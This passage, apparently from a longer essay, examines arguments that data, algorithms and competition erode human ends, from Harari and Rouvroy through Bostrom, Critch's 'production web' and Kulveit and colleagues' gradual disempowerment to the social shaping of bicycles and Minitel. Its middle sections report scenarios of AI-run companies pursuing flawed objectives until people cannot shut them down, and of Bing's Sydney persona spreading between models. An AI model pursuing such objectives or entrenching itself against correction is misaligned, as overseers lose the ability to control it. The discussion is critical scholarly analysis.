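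Harari's later book *Nexus* (2024) repeats the warning that people might dissolve in a torrent of information, but gives a different account of what information does. He criticises what he calls the naive view, that more information leads to truth and so to wisdom. He argues that information has mostly served to connect people, and that false stories often do this better than true ones. This weakens the case for dataism, because if a greater flow of data can spread delusions as easily as discoveries, how much something adds to that flow is a poor measure of its worth.

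*Nexus* also puts less weight on machines that know people intimately and more on machines that make decisions. Harari calls AI an agent rather than a tool because it can make decisions and produce ideas by itself. One of his main examples is Myanmar, where Facebook's algorithms, set to increase engagement, promoted hatred of the Rohingya minority. They could do this without anyone regarding them as wise. As a remedy, he looks to institutions that can find and correct their own mistakes, such as courts and scientific journals. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he repeated that AI is an agent and asked whether countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons. The question goes back to *Homo Deus*, where he pointed out that companies and nations already own most of the planet although they have no minds.

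### Steering people without persuading them

Antoinette Rouvroy, a legal philosopher at the University of Namur, and the philosopher Thomas Berns describe what they call algorithmic governmentality in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013). "Governmentality" is Michel Foucault's word for the ways in which authorities guide what people do. In the algorithmic kind, organisations automatically collect and analyse huge quantities of data to model people's possible behaviour, anticipate it and affect it in advance. This influence doesn't require anyone to believe in data.

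An organisation first collects data by default, before anyone has decided what the data are for. People give up this data without much thought, because the record of one purchase or journey means little. Programs then search the data for correlations, without anyone having to propose and defend a hypothesis. Finally, the organisation fits a profile to each person and acts on it, often by changing her surroundings rather than telling her what to do.

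People could dispute older statistics because they knew that somebody had chosen the categories. The nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet, for example, compared people with an "average man", who was also meant to be an ideal. A profile seems to describe only one person, changes continually, and is usually hidden from that person, who therefore has nothing definite to dispute. Mistakes don't discredit the system either, because each one becomes new data for refining the profiles. When operators search for terrorists or fraudsters, they aim to miss no real case, so they don't treat a false alarm as a failure.

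Rouvroy and Berns give the example of a traveller looking for a flight from Brussels to Pisa in three days' time. The airline's site shows a price of 180 euros. She spends half an hour looking elsewhere, finds nothing cheaper and returns to a price of 230 euros. The site has classed her as a captive customer. The sudden rise gives her no reason to buy, but it alarms her into buying at once and makes her less likely to think. If she changed computers, she would see 180 euros again. The example illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence for it, because Rouvroy and Berns name no airline and report no trials, and fares also rise when the cheap seats sell out.

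In a 2014 talk published in *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016), Rouvroy describes this as influence by reflex. An alert works before people have considered anything, whereas a law appeals to their understanding and will, and they can break it. Shops appealed to reflexes long before computers, for example by putting sweets beside the till. Profiling also lets a shop choose a different prompt for each customer and find out at once whether it worked.

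The traveller still wants to go to Pisa and still gets there, so her final end hasn't changed. Rouvroy and Berns write that even increasingly autonomous machines depend on their original design and carry their makers' expectations. Correction usually depends on people complaining, and their account explains how complaints might fail to start. In his Noema interview, Harari makes a similar point about a bank whose algorithm refuses a loan. The bank can't say why, and the applicant can't join a movement of people in the same position, because the refusal depended on a combination of details that may be hers alone.

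### Is a person an algorithm?

The first step of Harari's argument has drawn the most criticism. The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan calls him a "science populist" who sacrifices accuracy to storytelling (*The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari*, Current Affairs, 2022). According to Public Discourse, his account leaves no room for a self beyond a bundle of often conflicting algorithms, which makes it pointless to ask whether the self is free.

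The word "algorithm" can mean two things. In the strict sense it is a procedure with definite steps, and no biologist has written down the procedure by which a person falls in love. In a loose sense it is any process that turns inputs into outputs in a regular way. People are algorithms in that sense, but so is a river, which turns rainfall into a flow towards the sea. Harari needs the strict sense to compare people with computer programs, but the findings he appeals to mostly support the loose one.

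The abacus example is also weaker than it seems, because it assumes that joy and pain are like sums. A sum is the same on a wooden or an iron abacus because all anyone wants from it is the answer. But joy and pain may be more like digestion, and even a perfectly accurate computer model of a stomach digests no food.

Much of Harari's forecast doesn't depend on this, however. Meteorologists predict rain without supposing that clouds follow a program, and a company could predict its customers' behaviour in the same way. Without the first step, Harari can no longer suggest that a good prediction captures everything about a person, but the claim that machines will predict people well can still be tested.

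### How well machines predict individuals

*Homo Deus* bases that claim on a study of Facebook likes. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used data from 86,220 volunteers who had answered a 100-item personality questionnaire and shared the pages they had liked. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the questionnaire scores from the likes, then tested it on volunteers whose scores it had not been trained on. Friends of some volunteers also described them on a ten-item questionnaire. The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, against 0.49 for the friends. Ten likes were enough for the model to outperform a colleague, 70 to outperform a friend or flatmate, 150 to outperform a relative, and about 300 to match a husband or wife.

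These correlations are easier to judge as a guessing game. Take two people at random and ask which of them scores higher on, say, extraversion. If scores and predictions follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, then with a correlation of r the chance of getting the order right is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

That gives the model about 69 per cent and the friends about 66, compared with 50 for a coin toss. The model was only slightly more accurate than the friends, and both were often wrong.

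The study can't show that a computer knows people better than they know themselves, because it treated their own answers as the truth. For some outcomes, including substance use, Youyou and colleagues did find that the computer's judgements predicted better than the volunteers' own personality scores. But a personality score covers only a small part of what people know about themselves. People who take drugs, for example, generally know that they do, however conscientious they rate themselves. A fair test would have the person and the computer each forecast the same future choice, then compare both forecasts with what the person chose.

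Predicting what happens to people is harder still. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues ran the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families from the birth of a child. The organisers gave 160 research teams almost 13,000 variables, covering the years from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been through an eviction. They scored each entry on families whose outcomes they had held back, using

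R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) ÷ (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect model would score 1, and a model no better than guessing the average would score 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model using four variables picked by an expert did almost as well as the best entries.

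The likes study would score about 0.31 on this scale (0.56 squared), so the gap between the results is smaller than their reputations suggest. The tasks also differed. A personality test and a list of likes describe someone at roughly the same time, whereas a lot can happen by chance in six years. The teams also had nothing like the minute-by-minute records that Harari imagines, so their failure doesn't prove that such records would be useless.

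Researchers have since used language models to imitate particular people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), gave a model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer survey questions as each of them. The model matched about 69 per cent of their answers, while the participants themselves, asked again two weeks later, matched about 81 per cent.

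*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Tianyi Peng and colleagues, reports less encouraging results. They built "twins" from people's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and the twins. Across 164 outcomes the average correlation was only about 0.2, equivalent to about 56 per cent in the guessing game. Rich personal data helped the twins rank people but did little to improve their predictions of a given person's exact answer.

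The best results come from predicting choices in laboratory experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than psychologists' specialised models. But these were choices such as which of two slot machines to try next, and Centaur could use what the same person had just done in the same game. All these systems use language models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The evidence so far indicates that they can make useful predictions about individuals, though often no better than a friend could. It doesn't support the claim that machines know people better than they know themselves.

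This damages Harari's argument more than Rouvroy and Berns's. A company that wants to steer a crowd doesn't need to understand anyone in it. Suppose a better-aimed alert raises the share of visitors who buy from 4.0 to 4.2 per cent. The company is still wrong about nearly everyone, but it makes 2,000 extra sales per million visitors.

### Predicting a choice and judging what is worth choosing

Suppose, though, that prediction became almost perfect. A woman has to choose between a job abroad and one near her sick father, and she reads a program's forecast that she will almost certainly stay. She still has to decide whether she *should* stay, because a forecast of her decision is not a reason for it.

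A better program might forecast how satisfied she would be in each job. That would be useful, but she would still have to decide how much her satisfaction matters compared with her father's need for her. People already divide authority with experts in this way. A heart patient may accept everything the cardiologist says about the chances of surviving an operation and still decide for himself whether another year is worth the pain.

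Harari answers that humanists made feelings the highest authority, and if feelings are what count, whoever reads them best should decide. This argument works against someone who values her feelings only as a gauge of what is good for her, since she ought to prefer a more accurate gauge. But many people think a person's say matters because the life is hers. Likewise, few voters would agree to cancel an election even if pollsters could predict the result exactly.

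It is nevertheless easy to move from advising on means to deciding on ends without noticing. When Waze sends some drivers down the clear road and leaves others in the queue, it is only giving directions, but someone has had to decide whose time matters more. Drivers who see only a route can't object to that decision. The same could happen with a program that recommends university courses, if its developers measured a good choice by later earnings.

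The step from function to worth is weaker. Firms may not need conscious musicians once programs compose better songs, but that would make musical experience worthless only if value lies in contributing to data processing, which is what the argument is meant to prove. Someone who doesn't already accept this can reply that songs exist for the people who enjoy them. This step is therefore circular as an argument for dataism, but it could still come true as a forecast if the people who run firms and states act as though it were sound. Harari gives one reason to think they might. In his Carnegie talk, he said that even Hitler's and Stalin's governments built schools and hospitals for the masses because they needed soldiers and workers, and he expects states to lose interest in people they don't need.

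### Following a creed that may be false

Harari can also accept most of these objections and keep his conclusion. He told Noema that the authority of algorithms might well turn out to be "just a myth", but that people would believe it, grant the algorithms that authority and live in the resulting world. Religions have organised whole societies whether or not their gods existed. Moulaison likewise reads dataism as a myth, meaning a picture of reality that people use to act on it.

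If that is right, poor prediction makes things worse, because a society that deferred to an inaccurate algorithm would give up its own judgement without getting even the benefit that an accurate one would bring.

This version of the claim depends on whether people defer to the machine, and Rouvroy gives a reason why they might even if they don't believe in it. Some courts use programs that estimate whether a prisoner will offend again. If a judge follows the program and releases a man who then commits a crime, she can point to the score, but if she had overruled it she would take the blame herself. She may therefore follow it despite her doubts.

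The incentive is plausible, but it proved weaker than expected in Kentucky, where a law passed in 2011 required judges to consider a risk score before deciding on bail. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases there for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail at first, but the share of defendants they released before trial rose only slightly. Over the following years they gradually moved back towards their old habits, even though they still received the scores.

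## Competition that favours indifference to human ends

The Kentucky judges could return to their old habits because no rival court could take their cases, but a firm that ignores a profitable method can lose customers to its competitors. One version of the claim rests on this competitive pressure and does not depend on a creed like dataism or any special property of technology. In this version, organisations that spend less on human ends grow faster than those that spend more and eventually replace them, even if everyone involved would have preferred the opposite.

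The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early form of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines a future population of digital minds. Some spend part of their resources on things that people value for their own sake, such as art, friendship, humour and play, while the rest spend everything on earning more and copying themselves. Humans may have evolved a taste for art and humour because talent in them helped people to win mates and allies. Bostrom worries that these activities will stop being an advantage once there are more efficient ways to prove one's abilities, and that the minds that give them up will then outnumber the others. In a bleaker scenario, which he later compared to a Disneyland without children, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised modules until nobody is conscious any more, although industry flourishes.

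### How long replacement would take

The argument works for firms too, and a small calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose that every firm earns 5 per cent a year on what it owns. Firms of one kind spend two-fifths of this on things that people value but that bring in no income, such as a works orchestra or longer holidays. They reinvest the rest and grow by 3 per cent a year. Firms of the other kind reinvest everything and grow by 5 per cent. If the generous firms start with 99 per cent of the market, the two groups will be the same size after t years, where

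99 × 1.03^t = 1 × 1.05^t

t = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.05 ÷ 1.03) ≈ 239

After another 239 years the lean firms will have 99 per cent. A wider gap in growth rates makes this happen much faster. If the rates are 5 and 15 per cent, the groups are equal after about 50 years.

The generous firms' share of the economy can shrink without any of them failing. By year 239 the group is more than a thousand times its original size and pays for far more orchestras than it did at the start, but the rest of the economy has grown faster.

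The calculation also leaves out imitation, which could matter more than growth. Suppose that each year firms making up 1 per cent of the generous group copy their rivals and cancel the orchestra. At the original growth rates of 3 and 5 per cent, the two groups are then equal after about 46 years instead of 239. Most of the change comes from firms that switch, and their managers may do so with regret.

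### What the argument needs

The argument holds only if spending on human ends is a lasting cost. Longer holidays might make workers healthier and less likely to leave, and the generous firms could then grow just as fast. Even if the benefit were partial and lifted their growth only from 3 to 4 per cent, the lean firms would need about 480 years to draw level, assuming firms didn't copy each other. The argument therefore applies only to the part of what people value that doesn't pay for itself, and nobody knows how large that part is.

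The difference between the firms also has to persist. If the lean firms became as generous as the others after 20 years, perhaps because their founders retired or their staff demanded holidays, their market share would rise from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent and stay there. The analogy with natural selection is weaker because a new manager can change a firm's character, whereas animals inherit their parents' traits quite reliably.

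A rule that binds both groups of firms would stop the process. If the law made every firm spend two-fifths of its earnings on its staff, they would all grow by 3 per cent and their relative sizes would not change. Firms outside the law's reach could still undercut the rest, so Bostrom thought the only sure remedy might be what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, which could be a democratic world government. But a group of countries that taxed imports from lean firms might do nearly as well for a long time. A singleton would also face competition, since even a dictator depends on generals and officials and has to keep them from backing someone else.

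Finally, competition favours indifference only if buyers do not reward firms for serving human ends. Customers who paid extra for goods from generous firms could make up the two points of growth. But they would need to know how each firm behaves and have money to spend, which many could lack if machines take over the work most people live on.

### A trap without any replacement

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander popularised a related argument in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children. Alexander takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for whatever makes people keep up a system they all hate. He collects more than a dozen cases, from arms races to sweatshops, in which people compete for one thing and get ahead by sacrificing another. Their rivals then make the same sacrifice, so everyone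 ends up in the same relative position but without the thing they gave up.

In "Meditations on Moloch", Scott Alexander describes a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month if the water is clean, but its waste lowers every farm's income by $1, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so each owner makes $700 if every farm runs one. An owner who switches his filter off makes $999, while the others make $699. Every owner gains $299 by doing this, whatever the others do, but if they all do it their income falls to nothing.

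This is a different process from the one in Bostrom's paper, although Alexander treats the two together. On the lake, no owner's business grows faster than the others or fails. The owners respond to an incentive, and each would vote for a rule that forced everyone to keep the filters on. In the orchestra example, a manager can refuse the incentive for her whole career, but her firm will still lose ground to the lean ones. Persuading the existing owners is enough to save the lake, but saving the orchestras would also require persuading every newcomer.

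*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that making people only 95 per cent selfish would be enough to change the outcome. That depends on the numbers. Suppose 95 per cent selfish means that an owner counts a dollar lost by someone else as 5 cents of his own. Switching off his filter costs the other 999 owners $999 in total, which he counts as about $50, less than the $299 he gains. He would need to count other people's dollars at about 30 cents before he left the filter on. If the filter cost $50 a month, the objection would hold. A little unselfishness can also help by making owners more willing to agree on a rule and keep to it. It helps less against replacement, where generosity itself slows a firm down.

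Alexander lists several things that hold the process back. Resources are sometimes plentiful, competitors often have to please customers or voters, and people can coordinate. There are also physical limits, since even a ruthless employer has to let workers eat and sleep. He expects technology to weaken some of these protections, and the physical limits are the clearest case, because a machine doesn't need to sleep.

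### Competition between states

The political scientist Allan Dafoe made the argument more carefully in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Historians and sociologists had mostly used "technological determinism" as a pejorative term for the idea that technology shapes society while developing by its own logic. Dafoe thought that those who stress human choice and those who stress technology might both be right, at different scales. The choices of particular engineers, firms and villages can decide what happens locally for years, but over large populations and long periods, economic and military competition limits which arrangements last. He calls this mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, summarise it as the view that competition constrains the large-scale outcome even though everyone is free to make uncompetitive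 choices locally and for a time.

Nineteenth-century Japan illustrates this mechanism. American warships forced it to open its ports in 1854, and its rulers knew how badly China had fared against British guns. Within about twenty years a new government had replaced the samurai with a conscript army, opened a railway and made schooling compulsory. Few Japanese had wanted any of this for its own sake. Ellul left open the question of who decides what counts as output when people compare methods. In Dafoe's version nobody has to decide, because a state that measures success by something other than wealth and military strength risks losing to one that doesn't.

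Competition of this kind still leaves societies a lot of room to differ. Britain, Germany and Japan all had modern armies in 1910, but they differed greatly in religion, family life and who could vote. Conquest has also become rare. Hardly any state has disappeared that way since 1945, so competition between states now works mainly through imitation and relative economic decline, which are slower and easier to resist.

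Technology can change which kinds of state do well. In a 2024 article cited by Kulveit and colleagues, MacInnes and colleagues argue that an invention that seems beneficial may leave people worse off if it makes unequal states more competitive. Under competition, they write, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". By the same reasoning, competition can also benefit people. In Harari's account, states built schools and hospitals because they needed soldiers and workers.

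### Fuel prices in Germany

Researchers can seldom observe intentions, so it is hard to document an outcome that nobody intended. One small case that comes close involves German filling stations, where software that sets fuel prices automatically became widely available around 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first circulated in 2020.

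German stations have to report every price change to the competition authority, so the researchers had detailed prices, but they had no list of the stations that had bought the software. They inferred that a station probably had it if several abrupt shifts came close together: changing its prices more often, making changes of a different size, or reacting faster to its rivals. A station might have adopted the software because its local market was already changing, in which case a rise in its margin (the gap between the price and what the fuel costs the station) would not show that the software was responsible. The researchers therefore used adoption across the whole brand to predict adoption at each station, since a head office's decision is unlikely to depend on one station's local market.

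In the 2020 version of the paper, margins rose by about 9 per cent on average after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted it, but rose by 28 per cent when both did. That rise began only about a year after both had adopted.

A likely explanation is that the programs learned not to start price wars. Suppose a station cuts its price by 2 cents. If a person runs the station across the road and checks prices twice a day, the cut may attract extra drivers for hours. If a program matches it within minutes, hardly anyone switches, and the first station earns 2 cents less on every litre. After enough of these episodes, software set to raise profit will stop cutting prices, without the owners having to talk to each other or even think about it.

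Assad and colleagues could not see the programs or know what the owners intended, so some owners may have hoped for this result. The case also differs from the selection argument, since the software seems to have weakened competition, and the higher margins did not come from lean firms replacing generous ones. Drivers paid more for fuel, and owners got the profit they wanted. The case is good evidence that several optimising systems can together produce a result that nobody chose, but it doesn't show that human ends stop mattering.

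### A web of automated companies

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines the same kind of interaction across a whole economy. Several technology companies sell software that advises managers. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Those in construction, materials, property and utilities can soon operate without buying anything from outside the group, which Critch calls a "production web". They retire their human workers on generous terms, and for a while they sell people plenty of cheap goods.

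The companies' software follows large, opaque sets of parameters that early training adjusted for productive business practice, although the companies appear to be maximising production in their industries. Even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them quiet. Competition law offers little help, because American courts generally ask whether consumers are worse off, and the consumers are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The story ends with people losing farmland, drinking water and eventually breathable air, none of which the machines need.

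Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of being bypassed, and the ending is the same each time. He calls such a process robust, because it survives interference with any one participant, and agent-agnostic, because it doesn't matter who carries out which step. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It may be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by trying to stop her alone.

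Making one company's AI behave well, or closing that company, would therefore do little if another could take its place. Critch recommends also reducing the competitive pressure to a tolerable level and finding ways for companies to cooperate more. He compares the pressure to a control loop, which keeps a process on course as a thermostat keeps a room warm.

Critch's retellings change the order in which people lose their jobs but keep the competitive pressure in every version, so they can't show that the pressure itself is robust. In the version with banks, countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose significance, which assumes that common rules fail without explaining why. Critch does mention research showing that competition between companies has sometimes raised safety standards.

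It is also unclear why a company that served its shareholders would lose. It could automate everything, join the web, produce as cheaply as any rival and pass the profits to people to spend as they liked. Serving human ends would not make it less efficient, though owners who spent their profits would accumulate less than owners who reinvested them. Critch's companies harm people because their software pursues something slightly different from what anyone wanted. His story therefore depends on a flawed objective as well as competition, whereas the example of the firms with and without orchestras depends only on competition.

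### Six claims about gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument, in which people lose influence slowly rather than in a sudden takeover by AI systems. They use "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and apply the word to whole institutions as well as to machines. In shortened form, their six claims are:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments are fairly well aligned with what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
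2. People keep them aligned explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
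5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in others.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The second claim contains most of the novelty. A strike is explicit influence, because workers use it deliberately to get something. Workers also have implicit influence, because a factory that needs them needs them fed, rested, trained and able to get to work, and its managers will favour policies that keep them so even if nobody strikes. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

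To show how much the economy relies on people, Kulveit and colleagues point out that wages and other payments for labour have taken around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, while consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. The first figure measures income and the second spending, so they can't be added together. The connection between them matters more than their size, because most people have money to spend only when someone needs their work, and other people then work to supply what they buy. If AI took over the work, wages would fall, and so would the spending that directs production towards human wants. Governments could replace the lost income, but they would have to choose to do so.

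The figures do not measure control, however. A pensioner who lives on savings contributes nothing to the labour share, yet shops still stock what she wants. Someone who owned shares in automated companies could likewise direct production by spending the dividends. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income might keep people prosperous for a while, but doubt that any of these would preserve people's influence. They mention Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

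They give several reasons why firms would replace people even if many managers had misgivings. Copying an AI system takes far less time than training a person, and employment law raises the cost of human workers but not of machines. Expecting people to be replaced also helps to bring it about. A student who thinks software will soon do a translator's job is less likely to study languages, and an employer who agrees is less likely to train her. Both decisions leave fewer good translators, which makes the software more necessary.

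### Losing influence and losing the means to live

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In an economy that produces 100 units a year, people might decide how to use 90. Decades later, the economy might produce 10,000 units, with people deciding how to use 450. This would be relative disempowerment, because people would control five times as much as before but their share would have fallen from 90 per cent to 4.5 per cent. Most of the economy might by then be building computers to serve other computers, while people lived more comfortably than ever.

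Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet even basic needs. It could follow from relative disempowerment, because AI companies and people would bid for the same land, energy and raw materials. If the price of food and housing rose tenfold, those 450 units would buy half as much of them as the original 90 did, however high total output was.

People in the first situation could still pursue their final ends, and might do so more successfully than people can now. Kulveit and colleagues still consider it an enormous loss, since humanity could no longer direct most of its resources. Someone who cares only about how well people live could reject that value judgement. The likely path from relative to absolute disempowerment is a better reason for concern, because people with 4.5 per cent of the economy may be unable to protect even that share.

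### How the checks could weaken together

Governments regulate markets, voters restrain governments, and public opinion influences both, so a society might use one institution to correct another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all of these checks at once.

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep people productive. Oil states, the closest existing comparison, can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much, and Kulveit and colleagues say this makes them less responsive to those citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might also become less responsive, and with automated police and soldiers it would have less to fear from protest.

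Norway is an obvious counterexample, since it earns a great deal from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It was a democracy long before it found oil, so citizens who already control their government may be able to keep that control when the government needs them less. But the Norwegian state still taxes its citizens heavily and depends on their work, so Norway's case doesn't show what would happen if that dependence disappeared.

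Culture has depended on people to carry it on, so a sect that told all its followers to starve themselves would soon have nobody left to spread its teaching. If AI systems could write, repeat and develop ideas among themselves, harmful ideas might outlive the people they harmed. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models would then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This shows how a pattern can pass from one model to another, though so far people have done most of the spreading, because they found Sydney interesting.

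Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems could make one another worse. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence governments and public attitudes, and AI companies have similar reasons to resist regulation. Attempts to fix one system can also shift the problem to another. If people lose their wages and the state supports them instead, they depend more on the state's goodwill just as it depends less on their work. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI content would need more power over what they read.

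These links between institutions can also work in people's favour, since public anger can produce a law that changes an industry. Kulveit and colleagues say the links are neutral with regard to human values, so the links alone can't explain why things should get worse rather than better. The explanation has to be that firms, governments and individuals all have incentives to hand more work to AI. If some of them gained more by keeping people involved, the same links would spread that influence instead.

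The opening claim that institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want is also uncertain, because Kulveit and colleagues have only proposed measures of alignment, such as the share of large corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. If institutions already serve most people badly, people have less to lose but also weaker means of preventing the loss. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible, but they warn that limits on AI would cost money, which would tempt companies to evade them and put countries that adopted them alone at a disadvantage. They say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan.

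### Losing the capacity to intervene

In a short workshop paper, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to explain why people would fail to notice such a decline and stop it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) "Policy myopia" is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting dangers that are slower and harder to see. Sahoo argues that this habit would gradually destroy the ability to govern without AI, in three connected ways.

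AI systems that select information to hold people's attention would make dramatic events seem more urgent than slow ones. Officials would then fund whatever drew attention, even when they knew prevention would do more good. This effect has been called salience capture.

The next step is a "capacity cascade". Suppose a ministry has 100 analysts who study long-term risks, and each year it moves a tenth of those remaining to emergency work without replacing them. If a useful forecast takes at least 40 analysts, the ministry will be unable to produce one after nine years, even though no minister decided to stop forecasting. Rebuilding the team would cost money for years before it showed results, whereas an AI system could sell the ministry a forecast immediately. Officials would reasonably buy it, but they would then be less able to tell whether it was any good.

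The last step is value lock-in. Whoever sets up the AI systems has to give them objectives, but moral views change. Objectives written in 2026 might look badly wrong by 2050, when officials would no longer have the skills or standing to revise them. People would still vote and legislatures would still pass budgets, but their ends would be inert, in the sense used earlier, because systems that nobody could effectively question would make the decisions that mattered.

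In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures, and in 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions and important problems have a guaranteed share of attention. These figures follow from the model's equations and rates, not from observed decline. A model in which ministries hired a few analysts after each failure could produce quite different results, and real governments do sometimes create agencies after a disaster and keep them for decades. Sahoo's argument also doesn't establish that policy myopia is the *primary* cause of disempowerment, since firms could replace workers and states could lose interest in citizens even if every official thought carefully about the long term.

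The capacity cascade is still a useful addition, because a common rule would stop lean firms from replacing generous ones, but somebody has to be able to write and enforce it. Sahoo's remedies are deliberately inefficient. Constitutions would protect the budgets of bodies that work on prevention, and people would have to deliberate over the most important decisions themselves, even if a machine could decide better, so that they kept the ability to do it. A country that adopted these remedies alone would be at a disadvantage because it would make decisions more slowly than its rivals, much like the firm with the orchestra.

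## The view that people set the ends

In the arguments so far, people lose their say to something that isn't a person, such as technique, the technosphere or competition. Many historians and sociologists of technology think this is a mistake. When they study how a machine came to be built, they find people disagreeing about what it should do. Some of them stress how many groups help to shape a design, including its users, while others think owners and governments have the most influence. Economists tend to argue, on different grounds, that people who hand a task to a system usually do so because it gives them what they want.

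### How the bicycle got its shape

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) borrowed from the sociology of science the rule that researchers should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Under this rule, historians of technology should not say that a design won simply because it worked better. People at the time disagreed about what "working" meant, and historians need to explain that disagreement. Pinch and Bijker's main example was the bicycle.

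The typical bicycle of the 1870s had a huge front wheel with the pedals fixed directly to it. Each turn of the pedals turned the wheel once, so a wheel 1.5 metres across carried the rider 4.7 metres. Athletic young men liked the machine because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Women in long skirts could hardly ride it, and older men worried about going over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretative flexibility, meaning that the same machine was a success to some people and a dangerous failure to others.

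Manufacturers who wanted to attract more cautious customers tried tricycles, smaller wheels and eventually a chain. If the gearing turns the wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, a wheel only 0.7 metres across carries the rider 4.4 metres. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* explains that, for a while, many different machines had an equal claim to the name "bicycle". According to Pinch and Bijker, one of them took nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898, to become standard.

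The air-filled tyre had a similar history. John Dunlop offered it in 1888 as a cure for vibration, but racing cyclists didn't mind vibration, and many people thought the tyre ugly. The argument ended when riders who used it started winning races. Racers accepted the tyre as a way to go faster, which had little to do with the vibration problem Dunlop had meant it to solve.

This is awkward for Ellul's view that the most efficient method selects itself. Whether the air tyre was an improvement depended on whether people wanted comfort, good looks or speed. People did not always put speed first. In 1934 cycling's governing body barred recumbent bicycles, on which the rider leans back with his feet in front, soon after a rider had used one to break the record for distance covered in an hour.

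But no group directed the development of the bicycle as a whole. Riders, manufacturers and racing clubs all pursued their own aims, and the modern bicycle was the result. The study shows that human wants had a great deal of influence, but this does not mean anyone was in control.

### The French network that its users changed

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg goes further, arguing that users can reopen choices that designers thought they had settled. In *Transforming Technology* (2002), he says that modern technology embodies the values of a particular civilisation, especially those of its elites, and that other designs would embody other values.

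Feenberg's best example is Teletel, a French computer network of the 1980s. A 1978 government report argued that France must master the combination of computers and telephones or fall behind. The telephone company therefore gave subscribers a free terminal, the Minitel, on which they could look up information. Feenberg reports in *From Information to Communication* that the company delivered the first 4,000 terminals in 1981 and more than 5 million over ten years. Britain's Prestel started three years before Teletel, but its users had to buy an expensive decoder for their televisions, and it attracted only 76,000 subscribers in its first five years.

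French subscribers consulted the electronic telephone directory but took little interest in most of the other information. In 1982 hackers turned the technical-support channel of a service called Grétel into a way for users to write to each other. Its operators resisted feebly, then adopted the idea and made a fortune. Other services followed, many of them for flirting under a pseudonym. In the summer of 1985, so many people were moving between them that the network crashed, cutting off banks and government agencies. In 1986 students used a newspaper's messaging service to coordinate a national strike. By 1987 messaging took up 40 per cent of the hours of domestic traffic, according to Feenberg, while *From the Information Age to the Communication Age* gives about the same figure as a share of revenues.

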